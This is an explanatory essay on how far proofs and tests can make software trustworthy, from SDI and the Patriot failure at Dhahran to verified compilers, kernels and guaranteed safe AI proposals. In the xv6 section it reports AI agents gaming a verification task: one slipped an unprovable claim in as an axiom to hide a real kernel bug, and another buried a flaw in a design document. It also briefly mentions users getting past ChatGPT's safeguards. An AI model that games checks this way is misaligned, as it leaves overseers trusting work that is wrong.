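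Skeel noticed that this arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. The software needed only the time between two radar pulses. If both times had come from the same slightly slow clock, the errors would almost have cancelled, and an interval of one second would have been wrong by a millionth of a second. But programmers had modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles and had added a more accurate way of converting the time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and the programmers inserted it in only some of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained. The incomplete repair had created the fatal fault, which is the danger Lin had described in 1985.

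Patriot's designers had also expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, crews kept it in one place and ran it for days, against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. After four hours of running, the range gate would have shifted by less than 30 metres. A proof that assumed such short runs could have been valid and still given no assurance at the hundredth hour. An attempt to write a proof covering runs of any length would have failed, and the programmers would probably have found the mistake.

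The events that followed support Parnas. Israeli crews recorded their Patriots' performance, and on 11 February they reported that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of running. American commanders had refused to use such recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The programmers released a correction on 16 February, but they didn't use the Israeli figure to calculate when Patriot would stop working. The system lost its target at a shift of 50 percent, which it would have reached after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. A message on 21 February warned crews about "very long run times" but gave no number of hours. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock.

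The new software, one of six modifications during the war, reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers found the fault because people had used the system in the field, and they fixed it within about two weeks. Parnas expected a nuclear attack to leave them less than two hours to find and fix a fault.

### Testing the midcourse defence

The American system that most resembles part of SDI is the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). Its interceptors fly into space and release a "kill vehicle", which destroys a warhead by colliding with it. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, GMD grew out of a Clinton administration programme, and flight tests began in 1997. According to Bowyer, Donald Rumsfeld, defence secretary under George W. Bush, expected to deploy some missile defences before the tests were finished and argued that even a defence that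 didn't work properly would make an enemy hesitate.

The Missile Defense Agency (2018), which develops the system, counted 10 successful intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999. By December 2021 it counted 12 in 19. One more attempt can add at most one success, so the agency must have changed how it counted. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly* describes a further test, in December 2023, with an interceptor that could use either two or three of its rocket stages.

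Twelve hits in 19 tests is a success rate of 63 percent. If the tests were a fair sample of real attacks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 80 percent. A commander could improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If their failures were independent, four interceptors would have about a 98 percent chance of at least one hit. The Eastport panel's inference from separate platforms to a whole defence also assumes independence. But if all four interceptors home in on the same decoy, the extra three don't improve the odds.

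The tests were also unrepresentative of real attacks. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the latest annual assessment by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), published in March 2026, says GMD can stop a "small number" of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. It adds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability instead of reproducing a realistic attack. The tests have included too few kinds of countermeasures and sizes of attack, and enemies develop new missiles faster than the agency develops targets that imitate them. In the year to September 2025, GMD's flight test used a real target but only simulated the intercept.

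Better simulation might fill some of these gaps, but the agency stopped funding its main project for simulating the whole system in detail. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. GAO's *Mission-Critical Systems* (1992) had already listed both Patriot and SDI among the military programmes with inadequate testing methods, and gave inaccurate models as an example of what went wrong in such programmes.

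### Combat since 2024

Shorter-range defences have been used much more under realistic conditions. DOT&E reports that American destroyers with the Aegis system engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. In 2025 THAAD, a land-based system that intercepts missiles late in their flight, helped defend Israel against missiles from Iran and from the Houthis in Yemen. Patriot "showed some capability" against a salvo that Iran fired at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar during its 12-day war with Israel.

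These cautious judgements come from testers inside the Pentagon who have some independence from the Missile Defense Agency. The public assessment gives no interception rates, although a classified version contains more detail. DOT&E also says it can't judge Patriot's performance in Ukraine because it has no access to the Army's data. Its report ends in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the Iranian and Houthi attacks of June 2026.

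The combat record shows more about how engineers learn from attacks than about how often the systems succeed. The Missile Defense Agency has studied in detail how its systems behaved in these attacks, and DOT&E calls the results highly valuable for improving software and choosing what to test. Engineers have already updated THAAD's software in response. DOT&E wants them to put the updates through proper operational tests, which seems wise after the incomplete change to Patriot's clock.

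Some of this experience concerns battle management. During the attacks, a network called C2BMC passed information about threats between American sensors and weapons. It descends from the software that Parnas wrote about, though it handles far smaller battles.

### Golden Dome

In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for Golden Dome, a defence of the whole United States against missiles. The first phase is much narrower and is meant to deter a strike on the country's leaders and a limited attack by a "rogue nation", according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors* reports that officials hope to show an initial capability by 2028 and reach the intended design by 2035.

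Golden Dome's cost and funding are uncertain. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) gives the official projected cost as $180 billion, while independent estimates exceed $1 trillion. Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reported that the programme's leader appealed for funds in August. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that by November work was continuing on money from the previous fiscal year.

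The Golden Dome programme has at least avoided leaving the software until last, a mistake that the Eastport panel complained about in 1985. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, calls command and control the "secret sauce". Nine companies are jointly developing the software, which he describes as a "glue layer" that will connect existing radars, sensors and missile batteries. *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, March 2026) quotes him as saying that a live demonstration had shown it to be "comparable" to older systems so far.

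Larger tests followed. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, told a security conference in Maryland in August that the team had completed two live-fire exercises in eight months, according to AFCEA (2026). He said the exercises were meant to validate the software and its links between sensors and weapons, and that the next ones would be "bigger and more complex", DefenseScoop reported. He also said the team wanted to find out where the system fails. Parnas would have approved of that aim, but officials have released few details of the results.

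Officials also want to use AI. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior commanders see a key role for it in command and control. The Army hopes AI will reduce the number of people needed, and ExecutiveGov gives the example of checking that the system's timing data matches the time from satellites. Automating this check is sensible because people are bad at routine checks. But timing also mattered at Dhahran, so engineers would need to know what the software does when the two times differ.

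The Pentagon hasn't published Golden Dome's design, so outside scientists have little to assess. DOT&E says only that planning began in fiscal 2025 and that the defence will include several existing systems. Golden Dome will therefore share some of their untested weaknesses. The defence of Guam, a smaller project that will combine Army, Navy and Missile Defense Agency equipment on one island, gives an idea of the difficulty. DOT&E reports that the project's managers have significant gaps in their data and too few resources for the tests that would fill them.

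Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* raises the possibility that American forces overseas will also use Golden Dome's command software. They could then spend years using it against regional missiles and repairing it. That experience would help a great deal in finding ordinary faults, but much less in predicting how the software would handle a large attack on the United States.

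### The battle that has not happened

Nobody has built the defence that Parnas wrote about, so his main claim remains untested. The record does support his account of how software becomes reliable. Patriot's programmers in 1991 and THAAD's in 2025 improved their software because crews had used it against real missiles. DOT&E now says that the regional defences can handle "representative raids" of short-range missiles. It says only that GMD, which has never been used in combat, can handle a few simple threats. This comparison supports Parnas's account but doesn't prove it, because GMD also has the harder job.

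When a warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, people notice and engineers can repair the fault. But peacetime use may never reveal that the same system would lose track of a thousand missiles arriving at once. Decades of repairs after false alarms are therefore weak evidence that a system would perform well in a large war.

Parnas's claim was about what people could justifiably believe about a defence before it was used, and the Pentagon's own testers come close to agreeing with him. They say they can't fully assess a defence much more modest than SDI. They think a good simulation of the whole system would make this possible, which Parnas doubted. But they also say engineers need data from realistic intercept tests to check the simulation's accuracy, and the flight tests so far have included too few realistic countermeasures and large attacks to provide that data.

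## Where do errors turn up in software that has been proved correct?

Nobody had proved the software at NORAD or Dhahran correct, so we can't tell from those failures how much a proof would have helped. Since 1985, researchers have proved a compiler, several operating system kernels and other working programs correct, and people have then searched some of them for errors. If Smith was right, most of the errors should be in the proof's assumptions about the world outside the program.

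### From 500 lines to a whole kernel

When Parnas resigned, he had seen proofs only of programs well under 500 lines long. The best-known later examples are CompCert and seL4. CompCert is a compiler that translates programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. Its developers proved that most stages of the translation preserve a program's meaning. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) puts the time spent on CompCert at roughly 20 years.

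seL4, the operating system kernel that Paulson discussed, had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers finished the main proof in 2009. *PROMISE* (2026), a paper on automating proofs, describes this as the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. "Machine-checked" means that a program called a proof assistant checked every step. An anonymous web page, *seL4 and capability kernels*, gives the size of the proof as about 400,000 lines and the effort as 21 person-years, but cites no source. If that is roughly right, and effort grows in proportion to length, SDI's ten million lines would have needed about 24,000 person-years.

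AI agents have since greatly reduced the work such proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The two researchers still had to plan the proof, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Whenever they changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proof within several hours. Such quick repairs would have been useful for SDI, whose software would have needed frequent revision.

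The new proofs remove much of the 1985 objection about length. xv6 is still about 1,500 times shorter than SDI's software would have been, but Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions a formal proof by Anthropic that runs to 13 million lines. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected that nobody would read long proofs of programs, but people don't need to read a proof if a proof assistant can check it.

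People still have to read the theorem's claims and assumptions. For the main theorem about xv6, these consist of about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line description of the processor, together almost four times as long as the kernel.

### Random programs for eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. Csmith avoids operations whose outcome the C standard leaves open, so that each program has only one right answer. If the compilers disagreed, at least one was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

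Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler, including CompCert at first, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The six mistranslation bugs the team found in CompCert were all in its front end, the part that first reads the C program, which the developers had not verified. One bug affected a comparison between −1 and a number that could only be 0 or 1. CompCert treated both as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, so −1 became 4,294,967,295 and the comparison gave the wrong answer.

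Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler put numbers such as −44,432 in an instruction field that can't hold anything below −32,768. The model didn't include this limit because the developers had assumed the next program in the chain would reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so users would have seen an error message instead of a faulty program.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, which rewrite a program to make it faster, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in this part. By early 2011, after the main developer had extended the proof to more of the front end, CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they could not find a wrong translation with their testing tool, Csmith, despite using about six years of processor time.

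Csmith would miss an error shared by every compiler, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. This mildly supports the Eastport panel's plan to have different companies write different versions of SDI's software, but the team also cites an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared many errors.

### Three systems that had to survive crashes

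Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and reported them in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service can continue if one fails. The developers had proved that the servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing the systems, partly with a tool that repeated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports.

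| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A repeated message restored old data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A signal to the tool could make it accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request only once |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Most of the failed assumptions were about networks, disks and memory. Chapar's developers had assumed that the network would never lose or repeat a message, but the network service they used can do both. Verdi's recovery code deleted the old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Other code was written as if a message could be any length.

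One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that the developers had generated from a verified program. To help a server catch up, a function called itself once for every missed request, and it ran out of memory when there were more than 500,000. The proof was valid but didn't account for the computer's limited memory.

IronFleet's specification had a gap like the one in Smith's factoring example. The team changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their definition of correct behaviour didn't require each request to run only once. That requirement would probably matter to a bank's customers, because a repeated request could pay the same bill twice.

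The team found no errors in how the systems followed their protocols, although it looked for them specifically and they are common in mature unverified systems. It also found none in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems. The study is less informative about where the remaining errors are, because it covered only three systems. It also deliberately excluded bugs in the operating system and hardware, so it can't show that the connecting code is riskier than either of them.

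### What seL4's developers assume

The developers of seL4 list the assumptions behind their proof in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The kernel's handwritten assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches, its stores of recently used data, correctly.
- The startup code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
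- The developers have found all the conditions needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this.

The seL4 developers know that the last assumption is false, because a program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The original paper, *seL4*, also assumed that the compiler was correct. The developers have since removed that assumption on some processors by verifying the compiled instructions too.

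The assumption about devices shows how a kernel can follow its specification and still lose control of the machine. seL4 keeps programs apart using the memory management unit, hardware that checks every memory address a program uses. If a program tries to write to the kernel's memory, the unit blocks the write. But disks and network cards often write to memory without going through the processor, a method called direct memory access.

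Suppose the program that operates a network card tells the card to store the next message at an address inside the kernel. The card's write then bypasses the memory management unit and overwrites part of the kernel. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof must leave out such devices or verify the programs that operate them.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich included a model of a disk controller that writes directly to memory in their proof, so their theorem depends on how well that model fits a real controller. To check their model of the whole computer, they ran short test programs on an emulator (software that imitates a computer), a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They then proved that the model allowed every result they had seen. This is a sensible way to test the link between model and world, for which Smith said there was no theory. But they could compare the disk model only with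 the emulator, which is itself a model.

Avra Cohn had to explain these limits in the 1980s, when she worked on proofs about the Viper microprocessor. A research establishment of the British Ministry of Defence had designed Viper for safety-critical uses. Its designers described it at several levels, from an abstract account of what each instruction does down towards the circuits. In *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, Cohn proved with a computer's help that the top two descriptions agreed. She later analysed a more detailed one, called the block model.

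Cohn's proofs did not cover the manufactured chip. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she pointed out that a proof can only relate one model of a chip to another, because logicians cannot reason directly about the chip itself or its designers' intentions. She supported verification but, as Paulson notes, objected to publicity that exaggerated what people had verified.

### What the agents got wrong

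AI-written proofs seem to have the same weak points. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct using Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

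kirancodes removed the theorems, so that another AI agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and told it to look for bugs. It ran about 105 million tests in a night and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program by claiming to contain an enormous amount of data, because nobody had verified the part that reads the file's header.

A similar file exposed a bug in the runtime, the basic code that every Lean program depends on. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory a program requests. If the request is close to the largest number the computer can store, the sum wraps around to a small number and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. The program then writes far more data than will fit.

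The proof work on xv6 uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and its programs, and two more in the formal description of the processor or its translation into Lean. One kernel bug had survived because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which started with a memory feature switched on that the official specification leaves off. The kernel didn't work properly without that feature, and in this case the formal model matched real hardware better than the emulator did.

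The agents also proved a theorem that files would survive a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so the theorem was almost worthless even though it was true. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. Another agent could not prove a claim because the kernel had a real bug, so it added the claim as an axiom. An automatically generated list of axioms revealed the addition.

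*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports similar trouble in a project where agents wrote about 45,000 lines of proof and 87,000 lines of verified code. In each case it describes, the agents' own checks had passed before independent reviews and tests found the mistake. For example, one set of formal rules allowed a false proof. Proof assistants can also have bugs. Trail of Bits found one, since fixed, that let Lean accept a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hillel Wayne, in the newsletter Computer Things, considers such bugs much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong.

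### Leveson on requirements

Nancy Leveson, an expert on accidents in software-controlled systems, agreed with Smith that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. In a column for the *Communications of the ACM*, which the blogger egdaylight quotes, she made the stronger claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, proving that programs meet their requirements would prevent very few accidents.

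Some of the evidence in the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) supports her. Investigators blamed several aircraft accidents on "mode confusion", in which the software worked as its designers intended but not as the pilots expected. A proof of correctness would not have revealed the problem unless the specification had included what pilots would expect.

Other cases fit her claim less well. In 2004 a timer in the software at a Los Angeles air traffic control centre reached zero and shut the system down. The backup failed within a minute. Controllers could no longer speak to pilots, and aircraft came too close together at least five times. American regulators traced 242 recalls of medical devices between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, and in 192 of them programmers had introduced the fault while changing the software. The incomplete repair to Patriot's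 clock was a fault of this kind.

These cases don't refute Leveson, because they are near misses and recalls rather than accidents. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine challenges her view more, because it killed patients with massive overdoses and the National Research Council found that its developers had been incompetent at writing software.

Leveson's claim is also hard to test, because people can describe many coding errors as bad requirements. The failure at Dhahran, for example, involved both a coding error and a wrong assumption about how long crews would run the system. "Virtually all" is therefore too strong as a statistic, though she is right that a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still kill people.

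### Inside the proof and at its edges

Proofs have removed whole classes of error from the code they cover. According to seL4, its proofs rule out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other common errors. CompCert provides the best evidence because Yang's team put it through the same tests as compilers without proofs. Finding no bugs is less convincing without such a comparison. For example, *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports finding no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in widely used code, but attributes this to earlier testing.

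The errors that remained were mostly in specifications, unverified code and assumptions about the surroundings, as Smith's argument would suggest. This is partly because the proofs succeeded in removing errors from the parts they covered. If a program has 90 errors in the part a proof will cover and 10 outside it, proving that part correct leaves only the 10 outside.

The environments these programs ran in were also unusually easy to describe. Networks lose and repeat messages in ways engineers have known about for decades, and a tester can repeat a message on purpose. A language standard and a processor manual describe most of a compiler's environment. SDI's environment would have been harder to describe because it would have included an enemy trying to surprise the system.

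In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI system work out the rules of an unfamiliar computer game by playing it, write down those rules, and prove the lowest possible cost of winning. Lean accepted the proofs in all six runs. In two of them, however, the game could be won at a lower cost than the proved minimum, because the system had learned the rules incorrectly.

When the researchers told the system that a cheaper win existed, it revised its rules and proved the right answer both times. They could give this hint because they already knew the lowest cost.

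## What does a proof about an AI's world model claim?

Pan and colleagues' system proved theorems about a computer game, so its mistakes about the rules harmed no one. Other researchers hope to use the same kind of proof for AI systems that drive cars or diagnose diseases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common name and structure. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prominent AI researchers who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity.

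Dalrymple and colleagues first argue that tests are weak evidence of safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers want developers of AI systems that could do serious damage to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm and to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

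### From proposal to certificate

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI system sends a proposed action or plan to the verifier. The verifier uses the world model to work out what could happen as a result and checks this against the specification. If the proposal meets the specification, the verifier issues a certificate, a proof that other people can check, and the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the action is blocked.

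The world model makes it possible to prove claims about outcomes. Without one, a verifier could prove that a controller never orders a valve to open more than halfway, but not that a tank never overflows. The specification can also refer only to things the world model represents, so a rule against injuring pedestrians needs a model that includes pedestrians.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. A huge neural network could therefore propose a plan together with its proof, and people would need to trust only the checker, the specification and the world model. They would not have to understand how the network arrived at the plan.

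How much the world model must contain depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest little more than limits on the programs' inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. For one that diagnoses diseases, they suggest a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that contribute to illness.

### What the formula leaves out

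A certificate can be written in one line:

> P<sub>M</sub>(π violates S) ≤ ε

In words, in world model M, policy π violates specification S with probability at most ε.

- π, the policy, is the AI system's rule for acting. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, it determines the probability of each possible next action.
- M, the world model, takes a state of the surroundings and an action, and describes what may happen next and what the AI system will observe.
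- S is the safety specification.
- P<sub>M</sub> is a probability calculated inside M.
- ε is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. If ε is zero, the certificate is much like an ordinary proof of correctness.

The real world does not appear in this formula, so a mathematician could check the proof without knowing whether anyone had built the system it describes. Concluding that the real probability of harm is at most ε requires the further premise that the real surroundings behave in a way M allows.

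Dalrymple and colleagues include something close to this premise in their definition of guaranteed safe AI. The world model should cover every possible future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should be an overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. A proof that nothing bad happens in such a model also holds for the real system. The verifier has only the model, so it can't check whether the model meets this requirement.

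### Uncertainty without probabilities

People often know the probability of an event reasonably well, as with a roll of a fair die. At other times they know what could happen but have no good basis for saying how likely it is, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both cases.

Suppose a stranger's die lands on six with a probability somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, and a safety rule says that the chance of two sixes in a row must be at most 5 percent. Someone who treats every value in the range as equally likely gets an average chance of about 4.3 percent, so the die passes. But someone who sees no reason for that assumption has to consider the worst case, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, which breaks the rule.

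A world model can represent the second attitude with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The certificate then has to hold for every member of the set:

> For every P in M: P(π violates S) ≤ ε

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand, since such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI system. They suggest that the world model instead list a range of things each person might do. The verifier must then show that the AI system is safe whichever of them happens.

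A proof applies to more situations if the world model allows a wider range of behaviour, but it is also harder to obtain. If the model allows a pedestrian to jump in front of a car at any moment, no moving car can be proved safe. If it assumes that pedestrians always wait at the kerb, the proof is easy but doesn't cover a child who runs into the road after a ball.

### A tank with a valve

A tank at a chemical works illustrates how a specification becomes a certificate. The tank holds 1,000 litres. Liquid enters through an inlet valve and leaves through an outlet pump. The specification is that the tank must not overflow in the next 30 days.

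The policy is to read a level sensor once a minute, close the valve when the reading reaches 900 litres, and open it again when the reading has fallen to 700. The world model consists of these assumptions:

1. The tank starts with less than 700 litres in it and the valve open.
2. Liquid enters only through the valve, at no more than 20 litres a minute, and none enters while the valve is closed.
3. The liquid doesn't foam, expand or react, so its volume changes only as it flows in and out.
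4. The sensor is never wrong by more than 10 litres.
5. The controller gets a reading every minute, and its commands reach the valve at once.
6. The valve closes within a minute of being told to, except that each closing command has a chance of at most one in a million of failing.
7. Nobody else operates the valve or changes the controller.

Suppose first that the valve never fails. If the sensor reads 10 litres too low, the level can reach just under 910 litres without triggering the controller. At most 20 litres more can arrive before the next reading, and another 20 while the valve closes. The level therefore stays below 950 litres.

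The proof must then limit the chance that the valve fails. When the valve reopens, the tank holds at most 710 litres, and the controller won't close it again until the tank holds at least 890. That takes at least nine minutes, so there can be at most 4,800 closing commands in 30 days. If each has a chance of at most one in a million of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 4,800 × 0.000001 = 0.0048. The certificate is:

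> In world model M, policy π lets the tank overflow within 30 days with probability at most 0.005.

Adding the chances of failure gives a valid upper limit even if failures tend to come together, so this proof doesn't need the assumption of independence that weakened the Eastport panel's argument. The proof still depends on the figure of one in a million, which has to come from elsewhere, perhaps the manufacturer's records.

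The example contains both kinds of uncertainty. The valve's failures have a probability, or at least a limit on one. The inflow and the sensor's error have only a range, and the outflow has no specified range because the proof holds for any outflow. The certificate would therefore still hold if an AI system that nobody understands ran the outlet pump.

If a cleaner leaves a hose running into the tank, the second assumption is false. The theorem remains true, but it no longer limits the chance of an overflow. The certificate also covers only overflow, so a leak through the bottom of the tank would not violate the specification.

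### Six levels of world model

An engineer could write down the tank's seven assumptions in a morning, but a world model for a household robot or a medical adviser would be far larger. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | How people would obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | They leave their assumptions implicit in the training data and the AI system's design |
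| 1 | A simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | They train it on data |
| 2 | A learned collection of possible causal models, with probabilities | They train it, then check that it gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | People or AI systems write them, and experts in the subject examine them |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | They prove that each simplification allows everything the underlying physics allows |
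| 5 | None | They prove that the specification holds in every possible world |

A causal model describes which events tend to occur together and what would change if somebody intervened. Neither level 0 nor level 5 uses a world model, but a level 5 proof makes no assumptions about the surroundings. Ladkin's program for finding the greatest common divisor comes close to level 5, provided that the computer works. The tank can't reach level 5, because the proof would also have to hold in possible worlds where there is a hose.

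In the most familiar method, engineers write the model themselves, as they have for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues place these models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. They also mention hand-written simulators of epidemics, which nobody has derived from the laws of physics. By the paper's own definitions, most hand-written models would belong at level 3.

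People may not be able to write a world model by hand for an AI system that deals with the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. A language model could instead write it as a program that includes probabilities. People could read and audit the program, but the authors expect that making its predictions accurate will be difficult.

Another option is to learn the world model from data. Many machine-learning methods make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues favour a Bayesian approach, which assigns probabilities to many theories based on the evidence. Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually impractical, but researchers can approximate them with neural networks or by sampling many theories, and the approximation improves with more computing power.

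The most ambitious method starts from physics. Existing theories appear to be completely accurate within certain limits, and the specification could require the AI system to stay within those limits. The calculations would be immense, so researchers would build them up in layers, treating a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Even perfect physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that people would have to infer from observations, because nobody can deduce them from physical laws alone.

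One AI system can combine several levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might model sensors at level 5, but accept that social phenomena can't be modelled that rigorously.

Smith's diagram places the model between the computer and the world. The certificate concerns the link between the computer and the model. The AI system's policy takes the place of the program, and the verifier compares it with a specification written in the model's terms. The six levels are different ways of making the link between the model and the world more trustworthy, and the requirement that the world model cover every relevant effect also concerns that link.

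### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong, and want the guarantee to account for that. They suppose that a proof shows a policy always meets its specification over *n* steps, and that the chance of the model going wrong is at most δ at each step. The policy should then meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)<sup>n</sup>.

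For the tank, with one step a minute, 30 days is 43,200 steps. If δ is one in a million, the model holds throughout with a probability of about 96 percent. The limit on the chance of an overflow, which also includes the valve's failures, then rises from 0.5 percent to almost 5 percent. If δ is one in 10,000, the model is almost certain to fail within the month, and the certificate gives practically no assurance. The result depends heavily on δ, which the proof about the tank provides no way to estimate.

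Under the proposal, engineers would also keep checking the model while the AI system runs. At the tank, a flow meter could detect liquid arriving faster than 20 litres a minute. A monitor would then hand control to a simpler backup, which might close a second valve. The backup matters because switching off the AI system can be dangerous, for example when it is controlling a moving car. Engineers could also certify the system for a limited period and require a new certificate before it continued. A shorter period gives the model less time to go wrong and makes the proof easier.

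Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is one of their replies to critics who say the world is too complicated to model.

### "The only path"

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had made bolder claims a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They called proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities). They wrote that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems, and can then set exact limits on what an AI system may do.

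Tegmark and Omohundro distinguished between a world in which AGI turns out to be safe and one in which humanity has extremely high confidence that it is. They thought only proofs could provide that confidence. Parnas had made the same distinction about missile defence software, but he doubted that proofs could provide such confidence.

The plan by Dalrymple and colleagues starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the machines' physical properties. Engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these into larger systems, whose proofs would rely on the proofs of the parts.

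Some proposed uses are fairly modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. These devices would need much smaller world models than a general-purpose assistant.

The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, is more cautious. It says that guaranteed safe AI may not be the only way to obtain quantitative guarantees. For example, researchers might extract an understandable policy from a neural network and prove things about the policy directly. The paper's statements about social phenomena are also hard to reconcile with the claim that people can model social systems precisely.

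### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple led it from the start. Work began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

In an early call for proposals, ARIA said it wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI systems. One group of researchers would create a mathematical language and software for writing world models, specifications and certificates. Another would develop the AI needed to use them. A third would apply the results to real problems, and nine teams won funding for this work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

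ARIA dropped the second of these strands in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would soon exist anyway, and that he would probably have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the language and software instead.

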